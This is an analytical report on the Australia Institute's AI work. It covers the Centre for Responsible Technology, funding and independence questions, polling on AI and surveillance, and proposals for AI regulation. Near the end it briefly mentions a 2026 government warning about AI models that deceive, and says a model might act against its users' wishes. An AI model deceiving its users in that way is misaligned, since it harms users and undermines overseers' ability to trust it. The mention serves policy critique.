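# The Australia Institute and its Centre for Responsible Technology on AI

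## The Australia Institute and the centres that worked on AI

The Australia Institute is a public policy think tank in Canberra, founded in May 1994. It works on economics, climate and energy, foreign affairs and government accountability, and campaigns on its findings through advertising, petitions, opinion polls and evidence to parliamentary inquiries. Artificial intelligence has never been its main subject. Most of its work on AI has come from the Centre for Responsible Technology, which it ran from 2019 until around the end of 2023, and the Centre for Future Work, which studies jobs and wages. More recently, the Institute's economists have taken up the subject, as has The Point, a news site the Institute launched in 2025.

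Clive Hamilton helped set up the Institute to stir public debate, especially about the environment, and ran it until 2008. The economist Richard Denniss succeeded him and stepped down in 2015 to become chief economist. In the Australia Institute's *Special Announcement*, the board's chair explained that Denniss had found it hard to keep up his research and writing while managing a fast-growing organisation. Ben Oquist then led the Institute until 2022, when Denniss returned. Since October 2025 Denniss has shared the top job with Leanne Minshull. According to the Australia Institute's *Leanne Minshull* profile, she trained as a solicitor and is a former strategy director. The board's directors are unpaid.

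Journalists rarely mention the Institute without a political label. In the Australia Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the board's chair, John McKinnon, dismissed "leftist" and "left leaning" as words with little meaning today. He accepted "progressive", by which he meant an organisation that thinks the status quo is not good enough. His examples of what is wrong with it were widening inequality, climate change, unaffordable housing and large companies that pay no tax. The AI work grew out of similar concerns about how big companies use their power, what they pay in tax and how their workers fare.

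### Who pays for it

In the year to June 2025, the Australia Institute received A$10.06 million in donations, 92% of its A$10.88 million revenue. Commissioned research for businesses, unions and non-government organisations earned A$76,051, less than 1% of revenue. The Institute ended the year with a deficit of A$803,732, after a surplus of A$667,491 the year before. Staff were by far the largest cost, at A$6.66 million. The Institute spent A$1.31 million on advertising and marketing, nearly nine times what it spent on polling.

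On those figures, paying clients have little direct financial influence over the research. Large donors could have more, but the Institute does not publish a full list of them. Two foundations run by the Kantor family supplied most of the money in the first decade, and in 2025 the press reported a gift of undisclosed size from the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the mining magnate Andrew Forrest. The accounts have no separate revenue line for grants, so they do not show how much came from small monthly donors and how much from unions, companies or foundations. About a fifth of all donations, A$1.96 million, came from entities where a member of the Institute's board is also a director. The accounts also do not divide income by subject, so it is unclear who paid for the work on AI.

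In *Power our independent research*, an appeal to donors, the Australia Institute says it has no government funding. It also says it refuses donations and commissions from political parties, a rule that the Centre for Responsible Technology repeated on its own website.

### The argument about its independence

Critics mostly question how separate the Institute is from the Australian Greens, the environmental party to the left of Labor. In November 2023 *The Australian*, a national newspaper, ran an article on the links between the two. Several people have had roles in both. Hamilton stood as a Greens candidate in 2009, the year after he left the Institute. Denniss and Oquist both worked in the office of Bob Brown, a former Greens leader, although Denniss was also chief of staff to a leader of the Australian Democrats. Barbara Pocock, once the Institute's deputy chair, resigned before she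 entered the Senate for the Greens in 2022. Some Labor figures make the same complaint and add that the Institute and the Greens have similar policies on tax, climate, energy and defence.

The Institute answers that it has no formal political ties and will support or criticise a policy from any party. In the annual report, Denniss gave the example of a levy on gas exports that the Institute backed when Peter Dutton, then leader of the conservative Coalition, proposed it during the 2025 election campaign. A more recent example is an opinion article that The Point (2026) published in October, headlined "Shoebridge has diagnosed Australia's economic problems, but tax cuts miss the point". David Shoebridge is the leader of the Greens.

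Neither example is strong evidence. The Institute had campaigned against the gas industry for years before Dutton moved towards its position, and the article on Shoebridge supported his views on privatisation and housing before criticising him on tax cuts. In his letter in the annual report, McKinnon urged the Labor government to pass environmental law with the Greens and independents instead of the Coalition. The Institute and the Greens plainly share an outlook and have drawn on some of the same people, but that is far from enough to show that the party directs the research. The soundness of a particular poll or submission about AI depends on the wording of the questions, the data and the reasoning, not on these links.

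### The Centre for Responsible Technology

The Institute launched the Centre on Wednesday 20 November 2019, according to the Institute's notice for the launch event, *The People vs Tech* (2019). Experts from business, unions, universities, the media and non-government organisations met for a roundtable, and a public talk followed at one of the Institute's Politics in the Pub evenings. Peter Lewis, the Centre's first director, hosted the talk. His guests were Pia Andrews, a specialist in digital government, and Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar who writes about surveillance.

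Lewis was a director of Essential Media, a research and campaign company, and kept that job while he ran the Centre. The two roles overlapped from the Centre's launch, when the Australia Institute's *New Research Shows Public Concern Over Data Harvesting* presented a poll by Essential Research, Essential Media's polling arm.

In its launch release the Australia Institute set the Centre four priorities:

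- helping parents bring up children with healthy digital habits
- drawing up frameworks that organisations could follow to handle data responsibly
- finding out what AI would do to jobs in Australia
- rebuilding the "public square", meaning the shared spaces in which citizens debate and inform themselves

The Centre therefore first took up AI as an employment issue. Lewis made a broader case for the Centre, arguing that digital disruption was going ahead without limits because people assumed that technological change was good in itself and accepted any damage as a necessary part of progress. He thought universities, government and parts of business were already doing useful work on the problem but had no central place, free of commercial interests, to share it. Oquist, then the Institute's executive director, wanted "both guard rails and red lines" for technology and named worker surveillance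 among the harms he had in mind.

In practice the Centre spent much of its time on the large platforms. It published posts on its website calling for a royal commission into Facebook, regulation of Google's advertising business and tighter rules for social media influencers. It also published a book, *The Public Square Project*, and studied more than 69,000 tweets from two low points in relations between Australia and China in 2020. The study found no evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was using bots to steer Australian political conversation on Twitter. The Centre deserves credit for publishing this result, since the opposite finding would have helped its campaign against the harms of social media.

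The Centre dealt with AI mainly where governments or companies used it on the public. After Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, the Australia Institute's *Stronger Controls Around Artificial Intelligence Needed* set out the Centre's view that a named human should authorise every automated decision and be accountable for it. The Centre later opposed facial recognition in home quarantine apps and in shops. In 2023, it addressed AI regulation as a whole in a written submission to a government consultation, one of its last pieces of work.

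In *Opening Remarks*, Lewis (2022) described the Centre to a parliamentary committee in January 2022 as an independent think tank "under the auspices of the Australia Institute". His main colleague in public was Jordan Guiao. Melbourne University Publishing's author page, *Jordan Guiao*, lists him as a research fellow at the Centre and a former head of social media for Australia's two national public broadcasters, the ABC and SBS. He had also worked in Silicon Valley and wrote a book, *Disconnect*, about how people drift to extremes online. By October 2023 he had become the Centre's director, according to *Jordan Guiao*, the speaker page for his session on AI and creative work at SXSW Sydney, a technology and culture festival.

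### How the Centre ended

The Centre was still holding webinars in the first half of 2023. Its *Past events* lists one on 21 April about the personal data that fertility apps collect, with Lewis on the panel. On 12 December, Lewis and Guiao announced a new venture at Per Capita, another Australian think tank. They signed Per Capita's *The Centre of the Public Square* (2023) as convenor and responsible technology director, and thanked the Australia Institute for supporting their work with the old Centre "over the past few years".

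That note of thanks is the best evidence of when the Centre closed. Together with the festival billing, it suggests that the Centre closed in the last months of 2023, though festivals write their programmes well ahead and Guiao may have left his post before he spoke. Lewis and Guiao gave no reason for the move. The Australia Institute's *Centre for Responsible Technology* page is now labelled "Defunct", with no closing date or explanation. Money, a change of priorities or a better offer could each be the reason, but choosing between them would be guesswork.

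Much of the work continued under the new name. Rebuilding the public square, one of the four priorities of 2019, became the whole purpose. Per Capita's *The Centre of the Public Square* sets out a plan to criticise the platforms and try out better ways for citizens to debate public questions. The first project brought together people who use the National Disability Insurance Scheme, their families and academics in a shared online space. Lewis and Guiao also planned to work with the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney on AI's effects in different industries.

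The Centre's podcast, *Burning Platforms*, also moved to Per Capita, which adopted it in 2023. In it, Lewis and two regular guests discuss the politics of technology. The Australia Institute's *Burning Platforms* archive shows that the podcast had run at the Institute since at least early 2022, and Per Capita's *Burning Platforms* feed had a new episode as late as August 2026. The notes to at least one old episode now call Lewis the "Former Director" of the Institute's Centre and credit the programme to Per Capita, which can mislead readers about who published it. Lewis had also joined Per Capita's board by July 2024, according to Per Capita's *Rebuilding the Public Square, with Peter Lewis* (2024).

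The Institute did not open another technology centre. Its annual report for 2024-25 has chapters on economics, climate, foreign affairs, democracy, waste and Tasmania, but none on technology. AI appears briefly in a note about a research fellow who wrote on China's progress in the field, and at more length in the chapter on the Centre for Future Work.

### The Centre for Future Work

The Centre for Future Work studies the economy from workers' point of view, including wages, working hours, insecure jobs, public services and manufacturing. In 2024-25 its researchers argued that minimum wage increases had little to do with inflation, and gave expert evidence to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. That year they also brought more than 70 economists, union leaders and others to a symposium on living standards. The centre runs Go Home on Time Day, an annual campaign about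 unpaid overtime.

AI fits this programme because it too affects pay, hours and employers' control over staff. The Centre made submissions on digital technology and surveillance at work to a federal and a Victorian inquiry, and its October 2024 webinar on AI drew a larger audience than any of its earlier webinars. In June 2026 the Centre for Future Work (2026) published a set of articles from a symposium on AI and decent work.

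It includes a smaller body, the Carmichael Centre, which is named after the metalworkers' union leader Laurie Carmichael and hosts an annual lecture with RMIT University in Melbourne. The Carmichael Centre's research in 2024-25 covered how Australia could build its own wind towers and create jobs by doing so, and did not cover AI.

The Centre for Future Work's present tie to the Institute is unclear. In September 2025 the Institute called it "the Australia Institute's Centre for Future Work", and in its annual report that December it treated the Centre as part of the organisation. By mid-2026, however, the Centre had a website with its own email address, telephone number and copyright notice, and the Institute's name did not appear in the footer. Neither body appears to have announced a split, and a separate website does not prove there was one. The Centre's AI work up to 2025 can safely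 count as the Institute's, but it is more accurate to credit the 2026 articles to the Centre alone.

### The Point

The Point is clearly an Institute project, as its footer reads "an initiative of The Australia Institute". McKinnon presented it in the annual report as a way to make the Institute's research easier to read and to connect it with the news. The site has sections for opinion, explainers, fact checks and charts.

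These sections vary in authority. An explainer or chart by the Institute's own researchers usually rests on work that the Institute has published and will defend. The opinion section also takes articles from politicians and campaigners outside the organisation. When one of them demands a new law on AI, the article is evidence that the editors thought the argument worth printing, but it does not commit the Institute to the proposal.

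## What its polling shows about Australian attitudes

The Australia Institute publishes several polls a year, mostly on tax, housing, gas and the conduct of politics, and AI has hardly featured in them. It asked directly about rules for AI in one 2021 poll, and does not appear to have published any polls on data centres or deepfakes. Its most detailed survey on a related subject, workplace surveillance, dates from 2018. Other organisations provide better evidence of current opinion on AI. Their surveys consistently show that Australians are wary of the technology and want more regulation, but the results differ a good deal on how wary they are.

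### How the Institute polls

The Institute usually pays a research company to question members of an online panel, who have already signed up to answer surveys. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,502 eligible voters for it in March 2026, and YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,230 people for the June poll. The Institute has also used RedBridge, and in February 2025 it ran a survey itself on a panel supplied by Dynata.

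YouGov sets quotas to get roughly the right mix of people, then weights their answers to correct any remaining imbalance. If young men are underrepresented, for example, each young man's answers count for more. The method, called rim weighting, adjusts the sample to match the electorate on one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until all of them match. In March, YouGov weighted by age, gender, education, region, household income, vote at the 2025 election and vote in the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament.

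Weighting makes a sample more representative but less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can move the result. Pollsters express this loss of precision as an "effective" sample size. The March poll of 1,502 people had an effective sample size of 934, which gave a margin of error of 3.2 points, compared with 2.5 if everyone had been weighted equally. RedBridge's *Methodology Disclosure Statement* (2026) for a February poll gives an effective sample size of 1,497 from 2,010 voters.

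Both companies follow the disclosure rules of the Australian Polling Council, an industry body. They disclose the client, the fieldwork dates, the weighting and the full text of each published question, so a reader can check a headline against what people were asked. Compliance does not certify that the results are accurate, and it does not reveal unpublished questions. YouGov's March statement includes the text of two questions on housing and mentions two others without giving their wording. The Institute could have asked about AI without publishing the answers, though there is no sign that it did.

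### The few polls about technology

The 2021 poll accompanied a report on human rights and technology by the Australian Human Rights Commission, the national human rights body. Essential Research questioned 1,100 people for the Centre for Responsible Technology about three of the Commission's main recommendations. According to the Australia Institute's *Majority of Australians Support Limits on Artificial Intelligence and Facial Recognition Technology*:

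- 55% supported a pause on facial recognition until safeguards were in place, and 15% opposed it
- 62% supported human oversight of, and accountability for, all automated government decisions, and 12% opposed it
- 60% supported requiring all AI to comply with anti-discrimination law, and 13% opposed it

The Centre's release paraphrased the questions, so their exact wording is unclear. On each proposal, more than a quarter of people took neither side, which is a lot for something as mild as making AI obey existing laws. The release nonetheless called 62% a "vast majority". Peter Lewis said Australians had seen state surveillance in China and the pursuit of profit in the United States and wanted something different, but none of the three reported questions mentioned either country. His other job, at the pollster's parent company, meant that the Centre was not very independent of its pollster,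 though that is no reason to doubt the figures. The poll also predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to how people feel about AI today, though a fair one to how they felt about facial recognition and automated government decisions in 2021.

One of two other polls that touched on technology companies, run by Essential Research for the Centre's launch in November 2019, found that three-quarters of people were uncomfortable with platforms selling their information to other businesses, and two-thirds with platforms using it to tailor products and services. 56% were uncomfortable with the government collecting facial recognition data, even to check whether a child should have access to online content. Only 19% said they fully read and understood the terms and conditions of the websites they visited. According to the Australia Institute, Lewis found it confounding that people disliked uses of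 data that they routinely consented to. The release gave no sample size.

The February 2025 survey asked 2,009 adults about the Labor government's reforms, including the law banning children under 16 from social media. The Australia Institute's *Polling* (2025) reports that 55% had heard of the ban, the only reform on the list that most respondents knew about. According to its method statement, no outside client commissioned the work.

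### Surveillance at work

In 2018, the Centre for Future Work added questions about surveillance to its annual survey on working hours. The firm Research Now surveyed 1,459 people online between 26 October and 6 November, and Henderson, Swann and Stanford (2018) reported their answers in *Under The Employer's Eye*. The sample matched the population on gender, age and state or territory.

Among workers, 70% said their workplace used some form of electronic or digital surveillance, 20% said it used none and 10% did not know. Those who reported surveillance named an average of 3.2 types. The most common were monitoring of web browsing (43%) and of email contents (38%). Employers watched 18% of workers outside the workplace, and 10% said they had personally been penalised or disciplined because of surveillance.

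Of those polled, 92% said employers should tell staff when they used any form of surveillance, and 73% wanted legal limits on how employers used the technology. Opinion was more divided on whether surveillance was a good way to make people more efficient, with 37% agreeing and 53% disagreeing. About a third (35%) said they would prefer a workplace that used it.

The 70% is a share of employed respondents, not all 1,459, and it measures what workers believed their employers were doing. The figure would be too low if some workers were monitored without knowing it. It could be too high if the online panel had too many office workers, who are more likely to have work email accounts that could be read. The sample was not matched on occupation or education. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that no comprehensive data existed on how widespread such systems were in Australia.

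None of these headline results is specifically about AI, since an employer can log websites and read emails without it. They are also eight years old. Macdonald and Heap (2024), in *Submission to the House of Representatives Standing Committee*, still used the 70%, 18%, 92% and 73% figures in the Centre's case for regulating AI at work, but made clear that the survey came before the pandemic. By 2025 the annual survey had returned to its usual subject, and the Centre asked 1,001 workers about their hours and unpaid overtime (Macdonald 2025, *Too much work and too few paid hours?*).

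A newer poll suggests that demand for workplace AI rules has lasted. RedBridge surveyed 1,507 workers in New South Wales in January 2026 for Unions NSW, the state's peak union body. *Surging worker anxiety about artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 69% supported tougher regulation of AI in workplaces, including limits on invasive surveillance and a duty to consult staff. That is close to the 73% recorded in 2018, but the polls covered different populations and asked different questions, so they cannot show a trend.

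### Truth in political advertising

The Institute has polled repeatedly on laws that would penalise misleading factual claims in election advertisements. Its brief *Polling* (2025) reports a YouGov survey of 1,089 eligible voters, conducted from 8 to 10 April 2025, during the federal election campaign. In the survey, 89% supported such laws, 5% opposed them and 7% were unsure. Support ranged from 87% among Greens voters to 93% among Labor voters, with 92% among voters for One Nation, the right-wing populist party, but was 79% among people who backed other parties and independents.

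The question was about a law against "inaccurate and misleading" advertisements by parties and candidates, however they were made. A party's deepfake of an opponent might well fit that description, but the question did not mention deepfakes or AI. RedBridge's February 2026 poll included six questions on political and government advertising, and none of those mentioned AI either.

Of the possible doubts about the 89% figure, sampling error is the easiest to settle. If the panel is treated as a random sample, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 1,089), or about 1.9 points. Using the effective sample of 858 raises it to 2.1. The published margin of 3.3 points is larger because it is for a result of 50%, where sampling error is greatest. True support would then lie between roughly 87% and 91%. AAP's *Australians back trust reforms to fix broken politics* reports that an Institute survey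 in 2024 found 87%, so opinion may not have changed.

The panel, however, is not a random sample. Its members volunteered, and weighting can correct only for characteristics that the pollster measures. If people who join survey panels care more about politics than other voters of the same age, education and past vote, weighting will not remove the resulting error, and a margin of error calculated from sample size will not include it. Support is so high that only a very large bias could have produced a false majority, but a bias of several points is quite possible.

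The wording probably matters more. The question used the proposal's campaign name, "truth in political advertising", and described the advertisements it would ban as inaccurate and misleading, and few people will defend such advertisements. It left out who would decide what was misleading, what the penalty would be, and the usual objection that the law might restrict free speech. RedBridge did ask about free speech in February 2026, but as a separate question, so respondents did not have to weigh it against the ban.

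The Institute's June 2026 poll shows how much difference an alternative can make. YouGov found 79% in favour of a total ban on gambling advertisements. It then described the government's plan for partial restrictions, and 47% said the plan was about right, 10% that it went too far and 34% that it did not go far enough. At least 45% of the sample therefore supported a total ban without saying that the weaker plan fell short. Their support was presumably sincere, but many of them would settle for less. The 89% support for truth in advertising may be no firmer, and neither may the majorities for rules on AI, which respondents could back without giving anything up.

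### What other surveys found about AI

The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, has asked Australians twice whether the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. *Poll 2026* (Lyons-Jones, 2026) reported that 64% thought the risks were greater, up from 52% in 2024, while the share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 45% to 34%. The 12-point rise is too large to be explained by sampling error. The Social Research Centre surveyed 2,013 adults for the poll in March 2026, using the only online panel in Australia that recruits its members at random, by telephone or postal address. This is a better basis than a volunteer panel, but the response rate was still just 2.6% after accounting for everyone who refused to join, dropped out or skipped the survey.

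Two months earlier, the research company Talbot Mills asked 2,010 adults a similar question and found less alarm. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), published by the Minderoo Foundation, reports that 46% said the risks outweighed the benefits, the same share as in August 2025. The report's summary incorrectly describes this 46% as "most" Australians.

Much of the 18-point gap comes from the answer options. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) offered two positions, and about 2% of people were recorded as "don't know". In the Talbot Mills survey, 21% were unsure. The share who saw more benefit than risk was almost the same, at 34% and 33%. Without the undecided, the figures for risk are 65% and 58%, a gap of seven points.

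Other differences could account for the rest. Lowy asked about "potential" risks "to society", which may suggest larger dangers than "risks" alone. Who was surveyed also matters. In the Talbot Mills survey, 34% of AI users thought the risks were greater, which implies about 62% of everyone else did, so a panel with ten percentage points too many AI users would understate concern by about three points. The Unions NSW poll found an even lower figure, 38%, but it covered workers in one state and left out retired people, who tend to be more worried about AI.

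The share of Australians who are optimistic about AI varies less across surveys than the share who are pessimistic. A 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 47 countries, which the Centre for Future Work has drawn on, found that 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country. The summary that about a third of Australians think AI will do more good than harm is therefore safer than any single figure for how many fear it.

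Answers about regulation shift in the same way. When Talbot Mills offered three approaches, 36% chose strict rules even at the cost of slower innovation, 53% a "balanced approach" and 5% minimal rules. It then asked those who chose the balanced approach which way they leaned, and the total for strict rules rose to 69%. Strict rules were far more popular than minimal rules both times, and support for them had grown since August 2025, a period in which the government dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. In the same survey, only 9% had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, or its National AI Plan, the strategy it released in December 2025. After reading a favourable description of each, 57% expected the institute to be effective and 54% expected the plan to be.

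Polls by other organisations again show a similar pattern on data centres. In the Climate Council's *Pay to play*, 82% of 1,624 people told YouGov that governments should make new data centres pay for enough extra renewable energy to match their consumption. This does not suggest that people want the centres stopped. Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) found broad support for building them in Australia and described the public as cautious about AI rather than hostile to it.

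The Tech Policy Design Institute, another Australian think tank, reached a similar view from focus groups and a 2026 survey of more than 2,300 people. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. People are poor judges of what they would do in hypothetical situations, and many already use AI without such rules. In the Talbot Mills survey, 58% already used it at work or at home.

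## Its case for regulating AI and the large technology companies

The Centre for Responsible Technology criticised social media, facial recognition and AI on much the same grounds, saying that a few companies gathered people's information without real consent, ran services that were hard to avoid and rarely had to explain themselves. In July 2023 the Centre made five proposals for AI based on that complaint. The government has adopted none in full, though it has partly acted on privacy and copyright.

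### Platforms and facial recognition

The Centre made its competition argument to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) for the ACCC's March 2023 report on social media. In *No choice, no rules*, Guiao argued that Facebook and YouTube were "must haves", so users had no workable substitute if either platform restricted its service. He recommended investigating Facebook and Google for breaches of competition law, investing in Australian alternatives, and holding influencers to the same advertising rules as mainstream media. He also wanted to ban influencers from content that requires formal qualifications.

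Guiao's diagnosis held up well. According to iTnews' *Despite the popularity of TikTok, Meta still has the market power*, the ACCC found that Meta still had significant power in social media services. The regulator also listed excessive data collection and poor disclosure by influencers among the harms to consumers and small businesses. The proposed ban is harder to defend. Its restricted subjects included medical treatments, financial investments, health policies and anything related to the pandemic, so taken literally it would have stopped a YouTuber without a medical degree from criticising a lockdown.

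The Australia Institute later welcomed the government's decision to accept, in principle, four recommendations from an earlier report in the same inquiry. They included mandatory codes of conduct for designated platforms and an independent ombudsman for users' complaints. Bill Browne, who runs the Institute's democracy program, said Australia had already shown it could "take on the tech giants and win" by making Google and Facebook pay for news. He pointed to a rise in job advertisements for journalists after the law requiring this took effect in 2021. The rise is weak evidence, because many employers were hiring again then, after the first year of the pandemic.

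The Centre also studied Chinese influence on Twitter, out of concern that a foreign government might use a platform to manipulate political debate. *Tweet dreams* (Whelan-Shamy, Graham and colleagues, 2022) draws on two sets of tweets from 2020. The first contained 54,441 tweets from late June and early July that mentioned both China and Australia, or both Australia and racism. Relations between the two countries were tense because Australia had called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. The second contained 14,927 replies to Zhao Lijian, a Chinese government spokesman who had posted an image of an Australian soldier killing an Afghan child.

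To find accounts that acted together, the researchers linked any two that posted identical text within 60 seconds of each other, or that repeatedly retweeted the same post, shared the same link or replied to the same tweet within that time. They then read the most closely linked accounts' posts. They also examined the 100 accounts that replied most often in the first set, which had sent only 947 replies in total. More than a third of those replies attacked the Chinese Communist Party, and about a quarter were about racism in Australia, a theme that would have suited Beijing.

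Only 30 pro-China accounts were active in both sets. They looked suspicious, since their output rose from almost nothing to a peak around Zhao's tweet and many then went quiet, but little of what they posted was about Australia. Earlier studies by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, had reported large Chinese campaigns. Whelan-Shamy and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to sampling, because those studies had largely used accounts that Twitter had already suspended.

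The method would miss a campaign whose operators varied their wording and spaced out their posts. The first set also starts two months after Australia's call for an inquiry, too late to catch an early burst of activity. The published text has an "X" where the number of topic model iterations should be, a sign of hasty editing. It also treats convergence as a sign that the model fits the data, which convergence alone cannot show. The conclusion is still reasonable, because the researchers said only that they had found no evidence of a *major* campaign.

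The campaign on facial recognition came closest to the Centre's later position on AI. It began after a data breach at Clearview AI, a company that harvests photos from social media for law enforcement agencies. In the Australia Institute's *Massive Facial Recognition Hack Highlights Need to Call Pause*, the Centre backed a moratorium proposed by the Australian Human Rights Commission. The Centre wanted time to settle what consent people should give before a company captures and sells their image, how governments may use the information, and how securely companies must store and delete it. It repeated the call when the consumer group Choice revealed that Bunnings, Kmart and The Good Guys were using the technology in their shops. In the Centre for Responsible Technology's *A moratorium on facial recognition tech is required*, Peter Lewis said it was not good enough for a retailer to cite theft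 when customers did not know how it collected their data or whether it sold the data.

The Commission's proposed moratorium was narrower than the Centre made it sound. According to Biometric Update's *Australian HRC calls for partial facial recognition moratorium, new AI oversight*, it covered only decisions "that affect legal or similarly significant rights", and would end once parliament had legislated safeguards. It is debatable whether a shop makes such a decision when it checks faces against a list of suspected thieves. In 2021 Lewis had asked for a pause on the "development" of facial recognition, while the Commission wanted to restrict only some of its uses. The Australia Institute also quoted him saying that Australian AI could become known for its design, like Swiss watches and Danish furniture, but he offered no evidence that strict rules would achieve this.

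### Five proposals for AI

By 2023 the federal government was consulting on "safe and responsible AI", and the Centre's response raised the same questions about consent and accountability. Guiao (2023) argued in *No ‘Responsible AI’ without transparency and accountability* that ethical frameworks and voluntary pledges needed to be backed by regulation and real oversight.

Guiao first proposed that companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon be required to disclose which datasets they used to train their models and where they got them. Otherwise, he argued, nobody could tell whether authors had consented or whether the data was private. The argument is sound, and his other proposals partly depend on disclosure, since a novelist cannot claim payment if she does not know a company used her book. But he also complained that regulators and the public did not clearly understand how AI products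 work, and a list of datasets would do little to change that. He also did not specify how detailed the list should be. An entry that said only "public web pages" would be accurate but too vague to be useful, while an inventory of every page would be too long for most people to check.

Guiao was concerned that companies use personal information for purposes other than the one people gave it for. He wanted the Privacy Act to cover AI explicitly and to require companies to collect as little data as possible, use it only for its original purpose and obtain consent. He wrote that someone who opens a Gmail account does not expect Google to train AI on their emails. He said Google had changed its terms to allow training on any data its products captured, but the headline of the news story he cited was about scraped web data, not private email. The limit on data collection would also be hard to enforce,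 because it would allow the minimum needed for a product to work effectively, and a developer could always argue that its model works better with more data.

His third proposal was to pay copyright holders and the owners of any other data used in training. Authors were already suing OpenAI, and American actors and writers were on strike, partly over AI. OpenAI had agreed to license articles from the Associated Press, but Guiao thought such deals too haphazard and wanted all owners of large AI systems to be obliged to pay. The case for payment is strong for published books and journalism, which have owners to pay and an existing market for licences, but weaker for the online forums he also mentioned, where millions of people have each written a few sentences. Guiao did not choose between individual licences, a levy and collective bargaining, although the choice would largely decide who got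 the money.

Guiao also wanted independent oversight of AI bodies funded by technology companies. His example was the National AI Centre, which was training businesses and promoting ways to govern AI, and was then part of CSIRO, the national science agency. He described the centre as part of a A$1 billion Google initiative and argued that Google's funding should be treated as an extension of its business. He also recalled that Google had fired Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had criticised large AI models. The conflict of interest is plausible, but he did not show that it had affected anything the centre produced. The A$1 billion was for the whole initiative, not just the centre, and Gebru was Google's own employee, so her case is weak evidence of how the company treats outside bodies. Applying the same principle to the Institute would also be awkward, because it does not publish a full list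 of its own donors.

Finally, Guiao asked the government to draw up a register of AI risks and impose a moratorium on the most harmful uses. The uses he suggested were widespread political manipulation with tools such as deepfakes, social scoring systems that discriminate against particular groups, and automation in military systems and weapons.

This is the least developed of the five proposals. Guiao left the government to compile the register, with no test for what belongs on it and no way to challenge an entry. Two of his three examples are things governments do, so ministers would be deciding whether to ban their own programs. "Automation" in military systems could cover anything from an autonomous drone to a missile defence system that sailors have relied on for decades. People who spread political deepfakes may well ignore a moratorium or live overseas. The proposal also has no condition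 for ending the moratorium, unlike the one the Centre earlier proposed for facial recognition.

Guiao presented his proposals as a middle course between predictions that AI would end life on Earth and predictions that it would end scarcity, extremes he called "little more than hype". He gave no argument for dismissing either, though he warned against being naive about more plausible dangers. In July 2026 the Australian government itself warned about AI models that deceive. That warning doesn't prove him wrong, since it falls well short of predicting extinction, but it does show a gap in his submission. The submission dealt with what companies put into their models and what people might do with them, but hardly at all with what a model might do against its users' wishes. Someone would have to test a model to find out whether it was deceptive, because disclosing its training data would not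 reliably reveal this.

### Absent from the 2024 inquiries

The Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024, but the Institute does not appear to have taken part. The Australian Senate's *Submissions and additional information* lists 245 submissions, and neither the Institute nor either of its centres is among the named contributors. Nine entries withhold the author's name and one is confidential, but an organisation that campaigns in public would have little reason to conceal a submission. The Institute is also absent from the witness list in the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

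Lewis and Guiao gave evidence in Sydney on 21 May 2024, but they represented Per Capita's Centre of the Public Square. Without them, the Institute had nobody working on AI regulation in general. The Centre for Future Work was putting its case to a separate House of Representatives inquiry into workplaces.

It is less certain whether the Institute responded to the government's consultation on mandatory guardrails later that year. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* reports more than 300 submissions, most of them public. A web search found none from the Institute, but this is weaker evidence than its absence from the Senate's full list.

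Per Capita did respond, and its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended an AI Commissioner, a new AI Act and a list of the specific activities that count as high-risk. These recommendations partly fixed the weakest of Guiao's 2023 proposals. A commissioner would make someone other than a minister responsible for the rules. Any influence the submission had on policy should be credited to Per Capita, although the argument began at the Institute.

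### The case against new rules

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, thought new regulation should be the last resort. In *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), it told senators that "knee-jerk" rules could stifle the use of AI and waste its benefits. It advised governments to check first whether existing laws cover a risk and whether regulators have the skills and money to enforce them. If the laws fall short, it said, governments should clarify or amend them, and write new rules only if that fails. Any new rules should be technology neutral, and governments should weigh AI's risks against its benefits when writing them.

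The Productivity Commission's main example was health care. Software that makes recommendations to a doctor without replacing the doctor's judgement is usually exempt from approval by the medicines regulator. The commission thought generative AI might have made that exemption too generous, and suggested revisiting it before considering any new law.

Guiao could have accepted much of this, since naming AI in the Privacy Act would amend an existing law. The two sides disagreed more about copyright. The Productivity Commission thought clear arrangements for text and data mining (the automated copying of material to train models) could be "a major boost to AI development in Australia", although it also wanted to protect incentives for creative work.

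They also disagreed about what public distrust can achieve. The Productivity Commission argued that wary customers push businesses towards safer products, and noted that fear of mass surveillance had led some companies to limit their use of facial recognition. The Centre's campaign over Bunnings and Kmart is a good reply to this, because customers cannot avoid a technology they do not know is there. The Commission accepted that people may lack the information to judge AI products, which is a reason to make companies disclose more.

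The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, was blunter in its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It blamed "technophobia" for much of the demand for regulation, and complained that a national broadcaster had run four fearful stories about AI for every positive one. It thought Australian law already covered most of the harms. It also warned against copying the European Union's AI Act, whose definition of AI it considered broad enough to include the auto-sum function in a spreadsheet. The AIIA conceded that the Act was meant to exclude such simple software, but thought the boundary was still unclear.

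Most of this criticism does not apply to Guiao's proposals, which did not follow the European model. The main disagreement was over who should write the rules. The AIIA wanted government and industry to develop them together, and praised an AI testing tool that Singapore had built with companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Guiao warned about that kind of partnership in the proposal on industry funding. Businesses know their own systems best, but they also have the most to gain from lenient tests.

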